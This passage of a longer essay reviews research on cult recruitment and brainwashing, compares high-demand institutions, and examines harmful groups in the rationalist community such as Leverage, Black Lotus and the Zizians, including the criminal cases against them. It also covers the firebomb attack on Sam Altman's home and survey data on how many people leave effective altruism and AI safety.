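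People usually joined after a residential weekend workshop. As Barker explains in *In God's Name*, guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk without a member present, and members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. Barker reasoned that if this environment were irresistible, all the guests would join. She counted a decision as a real choice if a person could see more than one possible future and used their own experience and values to choose between them.

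About 90% of the more than 1,000 guests did not join. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), the book reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. The others who joined had soon left or become less involved, and most who left did so by choice. *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (Galanter, 1980), a psychiatric study of the movement's 21-day workshops, similarly found that 71% of guests dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined believed no more strongly than the guests who left late in the course, but they had weaker personal ties outside the movement.

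Counsellors and clinicians who worked with former members were not persuaded by this argument. They thought it remarkable that a single weekend could lead even 4% of guests to become full-time missionaries. By their figures, about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people went back to their jobs and families. They also said that nobody had claimed mind control worked on everyone, and that a technique can work on some people even if it fails on most.

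This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Barker disproved every kind of manipulation. But it doesn't contradict her main point, that the workshop could not overpower just anyone. It also doesn't show whether the 4% stayed because of the techniques or because Moon's teaching appealed to them. Clinicians can't easily tell, because they seldom see contented members or people who left without much trouble.

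The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to save the idea of brainwashing by using the word for a process that makes existing converts so committed that they find it extremely hard to leave. He denied that this process has anything to do with recruitment or with destroying free will. Converts can still leave, just as an abused wife may eventually leave her husband despite finding it very hard. A person's exit cost is what they lose by leaving, such as income, housing, friends or a sense of purpose.

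Dick Anthony, a psychologist, replied in a 103-page critique that this was the old theory in disguise and wasn't science. Zablocki (2005) divided the critique into 98 propositions and concluded that none was both correct and relevant. He was judging his opponent's work, so his count doesn't settle much. Still, workshop attendance figures can't refute a theory about people who have already converted. Barker's finding that most converts soon left is better evidence against it, at least as a description of typical members, though we can learn little from it about the few who stayed for decades.

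The two sides also distrusted each other's witnesses. Barker objected that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed, who condemn their old groups more harshly than those who left on their own. This reliance decreased over time. Langone (2005) compared two surveys of former members. In the one published in 1986, about 70% had been deprogrammed and 76% came from five groups. In his own, from 1992, respondents came from 101 groups, only 13% had been deprogrammed, and 60% had left without any intervention. But both samples were recruited through other former members, so they probably missed many people who had left quietly and moved on.

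Current members can be unreliable too. Kent and Swanson (2017) examined two court cases in which former members opposed current ones, and found that most of what the former members said was credible, while current members often lied. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to dismiss former members merely because they are angry with a group. Critics have also questioned scholars who accepted hospitality from the movements they studied. Barker had independent funding for her research, but she publicly defended academics who attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church.

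Another objection, made by Robbins in *Constructing cultist mind control*, is that the critics described conversion from the outside, as something a group did to a victim, but described deprogramming sympathetically from the inside, as a person recovering their own mind. A hostile observer could have described deprogramming, which could involve kidnapping the convert, as brainwashing.

Most social scientists now reject coercion as a sufficient explanation of why people join such movements. Some groups may still put members under intense and damaging pressure once they are inside. The evidence for a special technique that defeats a person's will is poor, but isolation, exhaustion, dependence and fear are familiar from bad marriages and workplaces.

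### A convent, a hospital, a start-up and an army

Many respectable institutions are high-demand groups, meaning they claim a large share of their members' time, money, relationships and beliefs. Several practices on lists of cult characteristics are common in convents, medical residencies (the years of supervised hospital work after medical school), start-ups and army units. A definition of "cult" that includes all high-demand groups can't be used to distinguish harm from commitment.

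| Practice | Convent | Medical residency | Start-up | Army unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours or little sleep | Prayers before dawn | Up to 80 hours a week in the US | Late nights before a launch | Night exercises |
| Deference to superiors | Vow of obedience | Senior doctors | The founder | Chain of command |
| Special language | Religious terms | Medical abbreviations | Business slang | Military acronyms |
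| A higher purpose | Serving God | Saving patients | Changing an industry | Defending the country |
| Separation from old friends | By the rules of the house | By the working hours | By the working hours | By posting |

None of these practices identifies an abusive group by itself. Stark and Bainbridge's definition excludes all four institutions, at least if the convent is in a Catholic country, but it would also exclude some abusive institutions. Ireland's Magdalene laundries, where Catholic nuns made women and girls work without pay, belonged to the most conventional church in the country.

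Some of Lifton's criteria work better if we apply them strictly. Lifton used "loaded language" to mean phrases that end a discussion. Jargon alone doesn't qualify, since every profession has it, and a doctor's abbreviation saves time in an emergency. Barker gives an example of loaded language in her account of "Amy", a well-educated young woman who joined a spiritual movement through its yoga classes and was later imprisoned for her part in an attempted hijacking. When Amy expressed doubts, other members told her not to intellectualise and to surrender more completely.

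Much of Amy's life resembled a nun's. She was celibate, fasted regularly, and called the other members her brothers and sisters. She was also supposed to follow a leader even when the leader made a mistake, a rule Barker compares to the army's. But Amy hadn't known about the movement's guru when she joined, and he was accountable to nobody. At a remote training centre in South America, she was afraid and exhausted, and she suffered sexual abuse under the pretext that it would teach her detachment.

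Convents, the military, hospitals and start-ups are at least subject to rules against such things. Catholic law forbids a superior from pressuring nuns to reveal their consciences to her, which limits what Lifton called the "cult of confession." An American soldier must refuse a plainly illegal order. A medical resident can complain to the body that accredits the hospital, and a start-up's employees can go to court. Such rules often fail, as they did for the women in the laundries, so an observer has to find out whether anyone has used them and what happened afterward.

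People can also lose a lot by leaving respectable groups. By this test alone, the army would look the worst of the four, because a soldier who walks out can go to prison. A resident who quits may still have large student debts, a start-up employee may lose shares, and a nun who leaves has no right under Church law to payment for her years of work. But the nun has normally spent at least a year as a novice and three under temporary vows before making permanent ones, and the soldier signed a contract that stated how long he would serve. Both had a chance to learn what they could lose by leaving before they agreed to it. Amy didn't, and her movement kept making it harder to leave by cutting her off from her family until she felt she had nowhere else to go.

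A group can therefore be demanding without being abusive if people know what they are agreeing to, can object to mistreatment, and can leave without anyone punishing them beyond the terms they accepted. Someone who demands little of another person's time can still be abusive, as when a therapist who sees a client for one hour a week talks him into sex.

### Four questions to ask about any group

Asking whether a group "is a cult" invites a yes or no, when most of what matters is a question of degree. Four narrower questions are easier to answer with evidence, and they apply equally to a monastery, a company or a campaign group:

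1. Who holds authority, and can members contradict them? It helps to find the last time someone openly opposed a leader about something important, and to see how they fared afterwards. It also matters whether anyone outside the group can overrule the leader.
2. How far does the group enclose its members' lives? A person who works, lives and socialises with the same people has fewer places to check what those people tell them. In the early years, members of the Unification Church believed that Moon could decide where they lived, what work they did and whom they married, according to Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*.
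3. Does anyone exploit the members? Long hours alone don't prove it. The question is who gains from the members' work, money or bodies, and whether the members would have agreed if they had known the facts.
4. What does leaving cost? Losing a job one has resigned from is normal. It is more worrying if a group threatens people who leave, publishes their confessions or tells their friends to stop speaking to them.

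The answers may differ for members of the same group. New religious movements have often had a small committed core and many more people who took part occasionally. Members also know different things. When leaders of the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, the vast majority of ordinary members did not know of the plan. Someone who interviewed only those members could have heard truthful accounts of a peaceful religious life.

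## Small groups that did harm, and acts of violence

Several small groups within the rationalist community have hurt their own members, and prosecutors have accused people connected with one group of murder. In 2025 Brennan, a member of the community, tried to find out why such groups keep forming. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to these groups, including members of Leverage Research and Black Lotus, and spoke to people who remembered the community's early years.

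Some of the interviewees were Brennan's ex-partners or former clients, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Brennan discloses this and thinks these ties helped get honest answers from people who are often hostile to outsiders. They may also have made some questions harder to ask. The ten interviewees were spread over several groups, so each group had only a few witnesses. Brennan calls the groups "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what a cult is, and adds that some of the half a dozen or so groups with very strange beliefs seem to have done no harm.

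### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study the human mind and society. Its researchers developed Connection Theory, which they hoped would explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people firmly resolved to tell the truth, then said what they "really" believed. The results could mislead them. For example, someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

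Much of this happened in "debugging" sessions, which could last six hours or more. When Connection Theory failed to explain everything, researchers tried bodywork (therapies that approach the mind through the body). They began to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", at first as a metaphor, could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. Over time, many of them came to see the occult as a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to fetch groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. Eventually, rival factions fought each other with occult rituals.

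Zoe Curzi, a former member, had made much of this public in October 2021. She described group sessions lasting hours in which she and her colleagues tried to identify and get rid of a demon they thought a rival group had planted in them. She wrote that she suffered serious psychological distress after she left. Anders responded in a public letter, expressing sympathy for people who had had bad experiences and promising more openness.

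Experiences at Leverage varied widely. Some of its research groups, which wrote about the history of civilisation or developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal to the end. Brennan's interviewees said that no single person was to blame in the worst groups. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because sessions she had undergone herself had given her panic attacks.

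The normal groups could do little about the others, because each group kept its research secret even from the rest of Leverage. Secrecy also made the troubled groups suspect sabotage. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved them from group to group, including some who were hurting others. Researchers lived together, dated each other, and relied on Leverage for meals and transport, and even to handle their mail. When debugging brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. This may have been kind, but some people who left found they couldn't cope on their own.

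### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about magicians, to help them ignore social norms and take control of their lives. They believed their leader understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of power over them. Former members allege sexual abuse and pressure to take drugs.

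The leader taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and that men mostly want sex and women mostly want resources for their children. If someone outside the camp was popular, he pointed out or invented ways that person exploited others. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual misconduct or the drugs, because it took so long to trust people again.

He also convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Anyone who accepted this and judged actions only by their results could conclude that almost no sacrifice was too great if it might cure him. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others to talk to the objector, but if three of them agreed with the objector and one agreed with him, he sent only the one who agreed with him.

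But some members have good memories of the camp. One said it was wonderful when the leader wasn't there. Another had spent years in a dead-end job before the leader put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days with a team of about a dozen people and found that he was good at it.

### Two groups that stayed functional

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also took in idealistic young people who thought they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. When he was tired in the morning, he told himself that the future of the universe depended on him getting up and learning to program. That thought might have driven him to a breakdown, and he says nobody could live that way forever. But he learned to drive, got his first programming job and became less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global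 health charities. Another resident remembered helping someone immigrate.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Anna Salamon co-founded, teaches workshops on how to think better. In its early years it sometimes mixed developing lessons, managing staff and doing therapy, so it could have developed problems like Leverage's. Brennan thinks it avoided them largely because it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each. CFAR kept a technique if it seemed to leave people happier and better off, and otherwise dropped it. At Leverage, the people judging whether a technique worked were often the people it was affecting.

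These comparisons are useful but fairly weak. Brennan knew how each group had turned out before looking for differences between them, and it is easy to find some difference between any two groups. People who had bad experiences at Benton House may also have been harder to find.

### Why some groups went wrong

Who joins these groups explains part of the harm. In Brennan's view, the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant, happy and part of the small elite that shapes humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems to solve. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised or barely able to pay for a bed in the Bay Area. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and the group accepted them. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, said people's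 experiences of the same group can differ greatly depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. But vulnerability alone can't explain the harm, since Blume was vulnerable too.

Inside these groups, people acted on ideas that hardly anyone had tested. Rationalists admire taking ideas seriously and showing agency, but Brennan points out that ordinary behaviour has a great advantage, because huge numbers of people have already tried it. Rationalists have sometimes done well by departing from it. For example, many took COVID-19 seriously while others were still saying that masks didn't work. But someone who stops trusting conventional experts may just trust someone else instead. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, said such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

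What the groups talked about also seems to matter. One interviewee described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you intended to let your comrades down. Brennan found that groups did better when they wrote software, published papers or built a giant dome in the desert, because they could see whether they had succeeded. Arguments about someone's intentions can't be settled that way. But the long conversations may partly have been a result of the groups' problems rather than the cause, as is often true of couples who are about to separate.

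Isolation made it harder for people to notice that their group's beliefs were unusual. If the only four people you see believe in demons, it can seem as if everyone does. The wider community sometimes added to the isolation without meaning to. Leverage had a bad reputation, so its researchers had to defend or apologise for their work at parties, and some stopped going.

Belief in extinction risk could make all of this seem worthwhile. Someone who believes that their procrastination makes human extinction more likely may not think ten hours spent examining it is excessive. A person who thinks AGI may soon kill everyone may also see little point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but may lack the skills for AI safety work. Some people in this position are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to the next. Others join whichever group promises to fix what is holding them back.

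High stakes can also distort a person's sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police might seem about as serious as an argument over the dishes. An interviewee who was familiar with the Zizians said that when every act has enormous meaning, small things seem very important and major ones may no longer stand out.

### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the Bay Area hoping to work with rationalists and effective altruists. To escape high rents, she and a few others lived on boats from 2017, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. Most of the group were transgender or non-binary. They were vegans and anarchists who regarded eating meat as a grave wrong, and they wanted to protect all sentient life from AI. They also believed the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting values.

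The group accused two rationalist institutions, CFAR and MIRI, of discriminating against trans women and ignoring animals. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to events after its staff raised concerns about her. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against a CFAR retreat. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and invented the name "Zizians". Its members don't use the name or agree that they have a leader. LaSota's lawyers reject both labels, according to Courthouse News' *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review*.

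Some of the group later lived in trailers on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California, and he sued them for unpaid rent. In November 2022, by his account, several of them attacked him, stabbed him dozens of times and ran a sword through him. He shot two of them and killed one, Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped a car in Vermont. He and one of the two people in it, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a gunfight.

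News reports usually link the Zizians to six deaths. Two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group. Zizians are accused of murdering the other four, and prosecutors in California also hold two Zizians responsible for Borhanian's death.

| Defendant | Main charges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal murder charge over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; faces a possible death sentence |
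| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty |
| Two people accused of attacking Lind in 2022 | Murder of Borhanian, on the theory that their attack led Lind to shoot her | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun charges in Maryland and Vermont | Denies killing her parents; cases pending |
| Ziz LaSota | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland; a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty to the federal charge |
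| Daniel Blank | Trespassing and gun charges in Maryland | Left jail on bail early in the year |

In early 2026 seven members were in jail awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Blank was released after posting $15,000, on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker, the Star Tribune reported. None of the cases over the deaths seems to have reached a verdict.

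Youngblut's case has moved slowly, and the hearing on September 28, 2026, was the first in more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defence, and she set another hearing for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). In July, the defence argued that there were reasons to doubt the official account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). Snyder pleaded not guilty in 2025 (Lacy, *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*).

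Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Zajko in June 2026. A neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded a car arriving just before 11:30 p.m. on the night of the killings and, two minutes later, a high voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". The county's chief prosecutor said he was certain that Zajko was in the house and had arranged the deaths, but that someone else may have fired the shots. He admitted that there was no "smoking gun" and that the motive was hard to establish, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). In a letter the year before, Zajko had denied committing the killings and complained that newspapers were portraying her and her friends as "the Manson family", according to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*.

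LaSota herself faces no murder charge. CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reports that in March 2026 her lawyer told the court she might be too mentally ill to understand the proceedings, and said LaSota had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The court ordered an assessment. Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reports that by November she was to represent herself in the federal gun case.

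Brennan attributes the violence to an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It starts from a sensible point, also made by critics of Roko's basilisk, that refusing to give in to blackmail removes the reason for it. So it can be worth becoming someone who never gives in, even if giving in would be better on any one occasion. In Brennan's account, the Zizians turned this into a rule that you should always escalate when someone threatens you.

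Such a rule helps only if other people know about it beforehand. Suppose fighting a threat harms you 100 times as much as giving in. Always fighting will leave you better off only if your reputation scares away more than 99% of the people who would otherwise have threatened you. A landlord who wants his rent, or an officer who stops a car, has probably never heard of your rule, so it won't deter him and you will end up in the fight.

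### Whether beliefs or coercion did the damage

Many academics who study abusive groups think that control comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader, and that beliefs merely justify it. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their own groups were different, and that beliefs were the main cause of the trouble.

Leverage is the best evidence for this. No one person was forcing the others to look for demons, and the people running the sessions suffered too. Their behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning that many of them thought the demons were real.

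The evidence from Black Lotus suggests that the harm came more from the leader than from the group's ideas. Members presumably kept most of those ideas when he was away, yet at least one of them thought the camp was fine without him. Choosing which follower would speak to a critic was also plainly manipulative. But his teaching made the manipulation easier by giving people a reason to distrust outsiders. Janja Lalich's idea of bounded choice, in which belief and social pressure together narrow a person's options, fits this camp better than either explanation alone.

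Brennan's argument about the Zizians relies partly on the case of Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Prosecutors allege that he killed Lind. If he did, he did it when nobody could have been depriving him of sleep or watching whom he spoke to. But LaSota wasn't the only person who could have influenced him, since he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence. Prosecutors also allege that he killed Lind because Lind was about to testify against members of the group, a motive that doesn't require any interest in decision theory.

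Brennan is inconsistent about how much anyone can know about the Zizians. Brennan warns that anything in the essay about the group's inner workings is speculative, because there are no former members to interview and members tend to cut off old friends. But the essay then describes the interviewees as "unequivocal" that decision theory was the reason for the violence. The interviewees had known members or their arguments but were not present for the violence. At least one person from the 2019 protest has since reported breaking off contact in 2022, so former associates do exist. The defendants' motives may become clearer at trial.

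Former members may also explain their experiences in the terms they know best. After years of tracing what follows from a belief, they may look for the belief that led them astray. They may also find it less humiliating to say they followed a bad argument than to say someone bullied them. These are reasons to want other evidence, though their explanations may still be right.

A belief in extinction risk can't have been enough to cause the harm, because people at Benton House and CFAR shared it without the same result. The more specific beliefs, about demons, selfish motives or escalation, are more likely causes, but they were strongest in isolated groups, so their effects are hard to separate from those of isolation. Leverage allows the closest comparison, since its research groups had the same founder, employer and housing. The groups with practical goals did better, which suggests that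 contact with the outside world protected people. This evidence is only suggestive, because Leverage kept moving people between groups, and those who were struggling may have ended up together.

I don't think this evidence shows that either cause mattered more, and much of Brennan's practical advice works on both views. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the group, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to distrust long, abstract arguments, especially any that conclude that it is all right to hurt someone. Brennan also wants rationalists to talk about "ethical injunctions", things you shouldn't do even if you have a very good argument for doing them. If a friend joins a worrying group, Brennan suggests staying in touch and having normal conversations rather than making them defend the group.

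### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

A person can also act violently without living in a group. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a firebomb. The authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, whose lawyer and parents say he is mentally ill.

A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to say this, and his parents want to protect him, but they also know him far better than any commentator does. Even if they are right, it is unclear what part any beliefs about AI played. People in a mental health crisis often take the content of their fears from what they have been reading and hearing. He might have become just as ill in a world without AI and fixed on something else. The subject may also have made his fear worse, since he could find well-known scientists who said the danger was real.

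Five months earlier, in November 2025, the campaign group Stop AI alleged that one of its co-founders had assaulted a fellow member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group said it feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies, so it warned the police and the companies. OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside.

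The episode can support either side of the argument about rhetoric. According to his colleagues, a founder of a group that says AI will kill everyone had stopped believing in peaceful protest. But those colleagues held the same belief about AI and reported him, which would have been much harder in a group under a leader's control.

### Who bears responsibility

After the attack on Altman's home, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, blamed an "apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky replied that only law can prevent extinction.

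Andreessen's charge combines a claim about cause with a claim about blame. Repeated warnings of extinction will plausibly lead a few people to consider violence, since someone who believes a company is about to kill their family can see attacking it as self-defence. The people who issue such warnings can foresee this, so they have some duty to say clearly that violence is wrong and to watch for people in trouble.

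People who warn that AGI could cause human extinction are not necessarily to blame for what a listener does. Suppose a doctor says publicly that cigarettes kill millions of people, and a stranger then burns down a tobacco executive's house. Most of us would blame the stranger, and would blame the doctor only if the doctor had encouraged the attack or lied about cigarettes. Andreessen might answer that the danger from cigarettes is well established and the danger from AGI isn't. That is a reason to be honest about uncertainty, but the doctor would also have been entitled to speak in 1950, when the evidence was still incomplete.

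The word "cult" adds little here because it implies that a group controlled the attacker. Reading warnings online, or even joining a discussion of them, doesn't put a person under anyone's control. If a group had directed the attack, the case for calling that group a cult would be much stronger, and its role would be a matter for the police.

Yudkowsky's reply follows from his view that it doesn't matter which company builds a superintelligence first. An attack on one executive leaves every other company free to continue and probably makes the public less willing to listen. Only governments can stop all the companies at once. A firebombing therefore wouldn't help even someone who cared only about preventing extinction. He had already told readers in "Death with Dignity" not to break ethical rules to save the world, so his position predates the attack.

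His critics can point to his 2023 essay in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, much as police may use force that private citizens may not. That distinction is real, and most people accept it in other contexts, but a frightened reader might remember only the airstrike.

An argument that rejects violence only because it wouldn't work has a weakness. Someone who loses hope in governments, or who thinks a particular attack would succeed, could accept the reasoning and conclude that violence is justified. Brennan's ethical injunctions are safer because they forbid killing regardless of what someone calculates it would achieve.

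### Why nobody can give a rate of harm

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen in many communities, but a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention. Testing this would require comparing the rate of harm among rationalists with the rate elsewhere, and almost every number in that calculation is uncertain.

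The half a dozen strange groups, some of which did no harm, had 30 to 300 members in total if each had between 5 and 50. The size of the community is even less clear. Nearly 500 people came to the Berkeley solstice in 2025, and a little over 3,000 took part in LessWrong's 2016 survey, but many more people read the forum than do either. If the community has between 2,000 and 50,000 members, the groups' share of it could be anywhere from 0.06% (30 of 50,000) to 15% (300 of 2,000).

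Deaths are easier to count, but the same problem arises. The table gives the number of killings per 100,000 members per year, assuming for the sake of argument that courts will find Zizians responsible for the four killings of outsiders.

| Period | Community of 2,000 | Community of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | 50 | 2 |
| 2009 to 2025 | 12 | 0.5 |

The American homicide rate in recent years has been around 6 per 100,000. The community's rate could be about eight times that or less than a tenth of it, depending on who counts as a member and when the count starts. Starting in 2022 is unfair because it means choosing the period for its killings, but starting in 2009 includes years when the community was much smaller.

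All four killings also involve a single small group. If LaSota had never moved to California, there might well have been none, so the rate is a poor basis for predicting what another group will do.

The whole country is also a poor comparison, because many rationalists are well-educated professionals, who rarely commit murder, while many members of the harmful groups were poor, ill or estranged from their families. For abuse short of murder, a fair comparison might be other Bay Area circles that spend long hours on psychology and feelings. Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre on the Californian coast, and Circling, a practice in which people talk about how they are relating to one another. Nobody has counted the abusive groups in those circles. Outsiders also probably hear about more of the rationalists' troubles, because rationalists write about them at length online.

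A rate of violence has to define membership the same way when counting the violent members and when counting all members. Snyder's main known connection to LaSota's ideas was her blog. If reading it is enough to make him a member, the total must also include everyone else who read it and hurt nobody.

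## How and why members leave

People who leave these communities are even harder to count than members, because they can stop reading a forum or going to meetups without telling anyone. "Leaving" can also mean four different things. A person may stop believing that AI threatens humanity, or may still believe it but take a job unrelated to AI. A safety researcher may keep the job but move away from Berkeley and stop seeing other rationalists. An employee may quit an AI company in protest because they take the danger seriously. Such an employee is, if anything, more committed than some of the colleagues who stay.

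### Becoming an "ex"

For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former Catholic nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, including former doctors, police officers and nuns. She found that they tended to go through four stages: having first doubts, looking for alternatives, reaching a turning point, and creating an "ex-role".

An AI safety researcher might begin to doubt that her project helps, then start reading job adverts and imagining a different life. The birth of a child might then prompt her to resign. People at parties may still ask for her p(doom) after she leaves, so she also has to work out how to be a former safety researcher.

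Ebaugh studied people who chose to leave a role that mattered to them, so her account of creating an ex-role does not apply to someone who lost interest after three meetups. She also relied on her interviewees' memories, and people may remember a messy departure as a neat series of steps.

The American sociologist David Bromley was more interested in how a group's reputation affects the way people leave it. *Ex-Mormon Narratives and Pastoral Apologetics*, a study of former Mormons published in the journal *Dialogue*, sets out his three kinds of leaver:

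- A defector leaves a respected organisation quietly, after trying to settle the problem inside it. In a passage that Bitter Winter, a magazine that tends to defend new religious movements, quotes from Bromley, the organisation's authorities "grant permission" for the exit and control how it happens.
- A whistleblower gives an outside regulator evidence that an organisation has broken specific rules. Such people often want to remain members.
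- An apostate joins the group's opponents and condemns it as a whole. The typical story is a "captivity narrative", in which an innocent person falls under the group's power, suffers, escapes and warns others.

Bromley thinks people who leave a group mostly become apostates when the public already regards it as dangerous, because the group's opponents are ready to welcome them and want a story that explains why they joined. If he is right, former rationalists may publish more hostile accounts now that the movement is under attack, even if it treats its members no worse than before.

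His categories of defector, whistleblower and apostate fit companies and churches better than they fit a loose movement. Effective altruism has no membership to resign from, so nobody can grant permission to leave. Most people who leave therefore fit none of these categories and just stop turning up.

### How many people leave

Effective altruists have tried to measure how often people lose their motivation, which they call "value drift", because it affects their plans. For example, someone who intends to save for 20 years and then give the money away may no longer want to by then. The figures cover the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or factory farming, so they are of little use for estimating how many people stop worrying about AI.

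Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, looked at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. He grouped them by whether they gave roughly half or roughly a tenth of their income, or a comparable share of their time. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared Savoie's figures with several others. Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers valuable.

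| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's contacts giving about 50% | 16 | 5 years | 44% had become much less committed |
| Savoie's contacts giving about 10% | 22 | 5 years | 64% had become much less committed |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% had dropped out, 12% were less involved |
| Guests at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | About 14% had dropped out |
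| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% had dropped out |
| People who took the movement's 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% had gone, judging by a later survey |

Savoie's figures look alarming partly because they include people who cut back without leaving. Most of the big donors who gave less were still giving about a tenth of their income, and only about two of the 16 had left altogether. He found no single cause, but many had started work, moved to another city, married or had children.

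Todd estimated that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would become less involved or leave within five years. He estimated 40% for people who had pledged to give 10% of their income but otherwise took little part. He thought friends and colleagues in the movement were probably the main reason for the difference.

These rates are fairly low for a movement that attracts people in their twenties. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% estimate for the 2,000 most engaged members with 54% for keen members of Southern Baptist megachurch youth groups. The figure for volunteers in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, is between 15% and 51%. But church youth groups lose teenagers when they leave home, so that comparison makes effective altruism look better. Savoie and Todd, both writing before FTX collapsed in 2022, noted that the movement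 had not yet faced a major scandal.

Estimates of how many members stay can vary widely with the method used. Hurford, in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, estimated in three ways how many effective altruists were still involved after four or five years. Matching email addresses across surveys gave 16%, comparing the dates when people said they had joined gave 60%, and projecting forward one year of data on donation pledges gave 74%. He preferred 60%, since many people change their email address.

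A 2021 check suggests that the first method can greatly overstate how many people leave. It started with 129 people who had said the year before that they worked for effective altruist organisations. Automatic matching found only 70% of them still taking part in the movement's activities, but a manual search for the other 39 found that only about six had left. That is roughly 5% in a year, though with so few departures the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

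AI safety has even less data, mainly a report by MATS that about 80% of its 446 former fellows have stayed in the field. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 former fellows replied, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. The true figure would be about 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because busy researchers also ignore surveys, but it could be much lower. MATS describes the 123 people who answered its 2025 survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

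One person in the 2024 survey found the programme slightly negative and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another was doing academic work on other subjects and thinking about alignment in their spare time. A single retention figure can't distinguish someone who has left the work but still holds the belief, as this second person did, from someone who has given up both.

People who drift away quietly are missing from nearly all of this evidence. The movement advertises its surveys to people who still read its forums and newsletters. Savoie included only people he had kept in touch with, and he admitted that he tends to lose touch with those who leave. People who have stopped caring have little reason to answer a questionnaire, and even less to write an essay about leaving. In Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but nobody has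 followed up to find out how many did.

Hurford suspects that most of the missing people left for ordinary reasons. He identified strongly with the atheist movement around 2010, then lost interest and found effective altruism. Reducing the influence of religion no longer seemed important to him. He had no quarrel or escape to write about, so a researcher studying former atheist activists would probably never have heard of him.

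### Giving up the belief

A writer on the EA Forum described changing their mind after about a decade of thinking AI was humanity's greatest threat. They had read *Superintelligence* when it came out, but books by the physicist David Deutsch later persuaded them that the usual argument for that view misunderstands what knowledge is.

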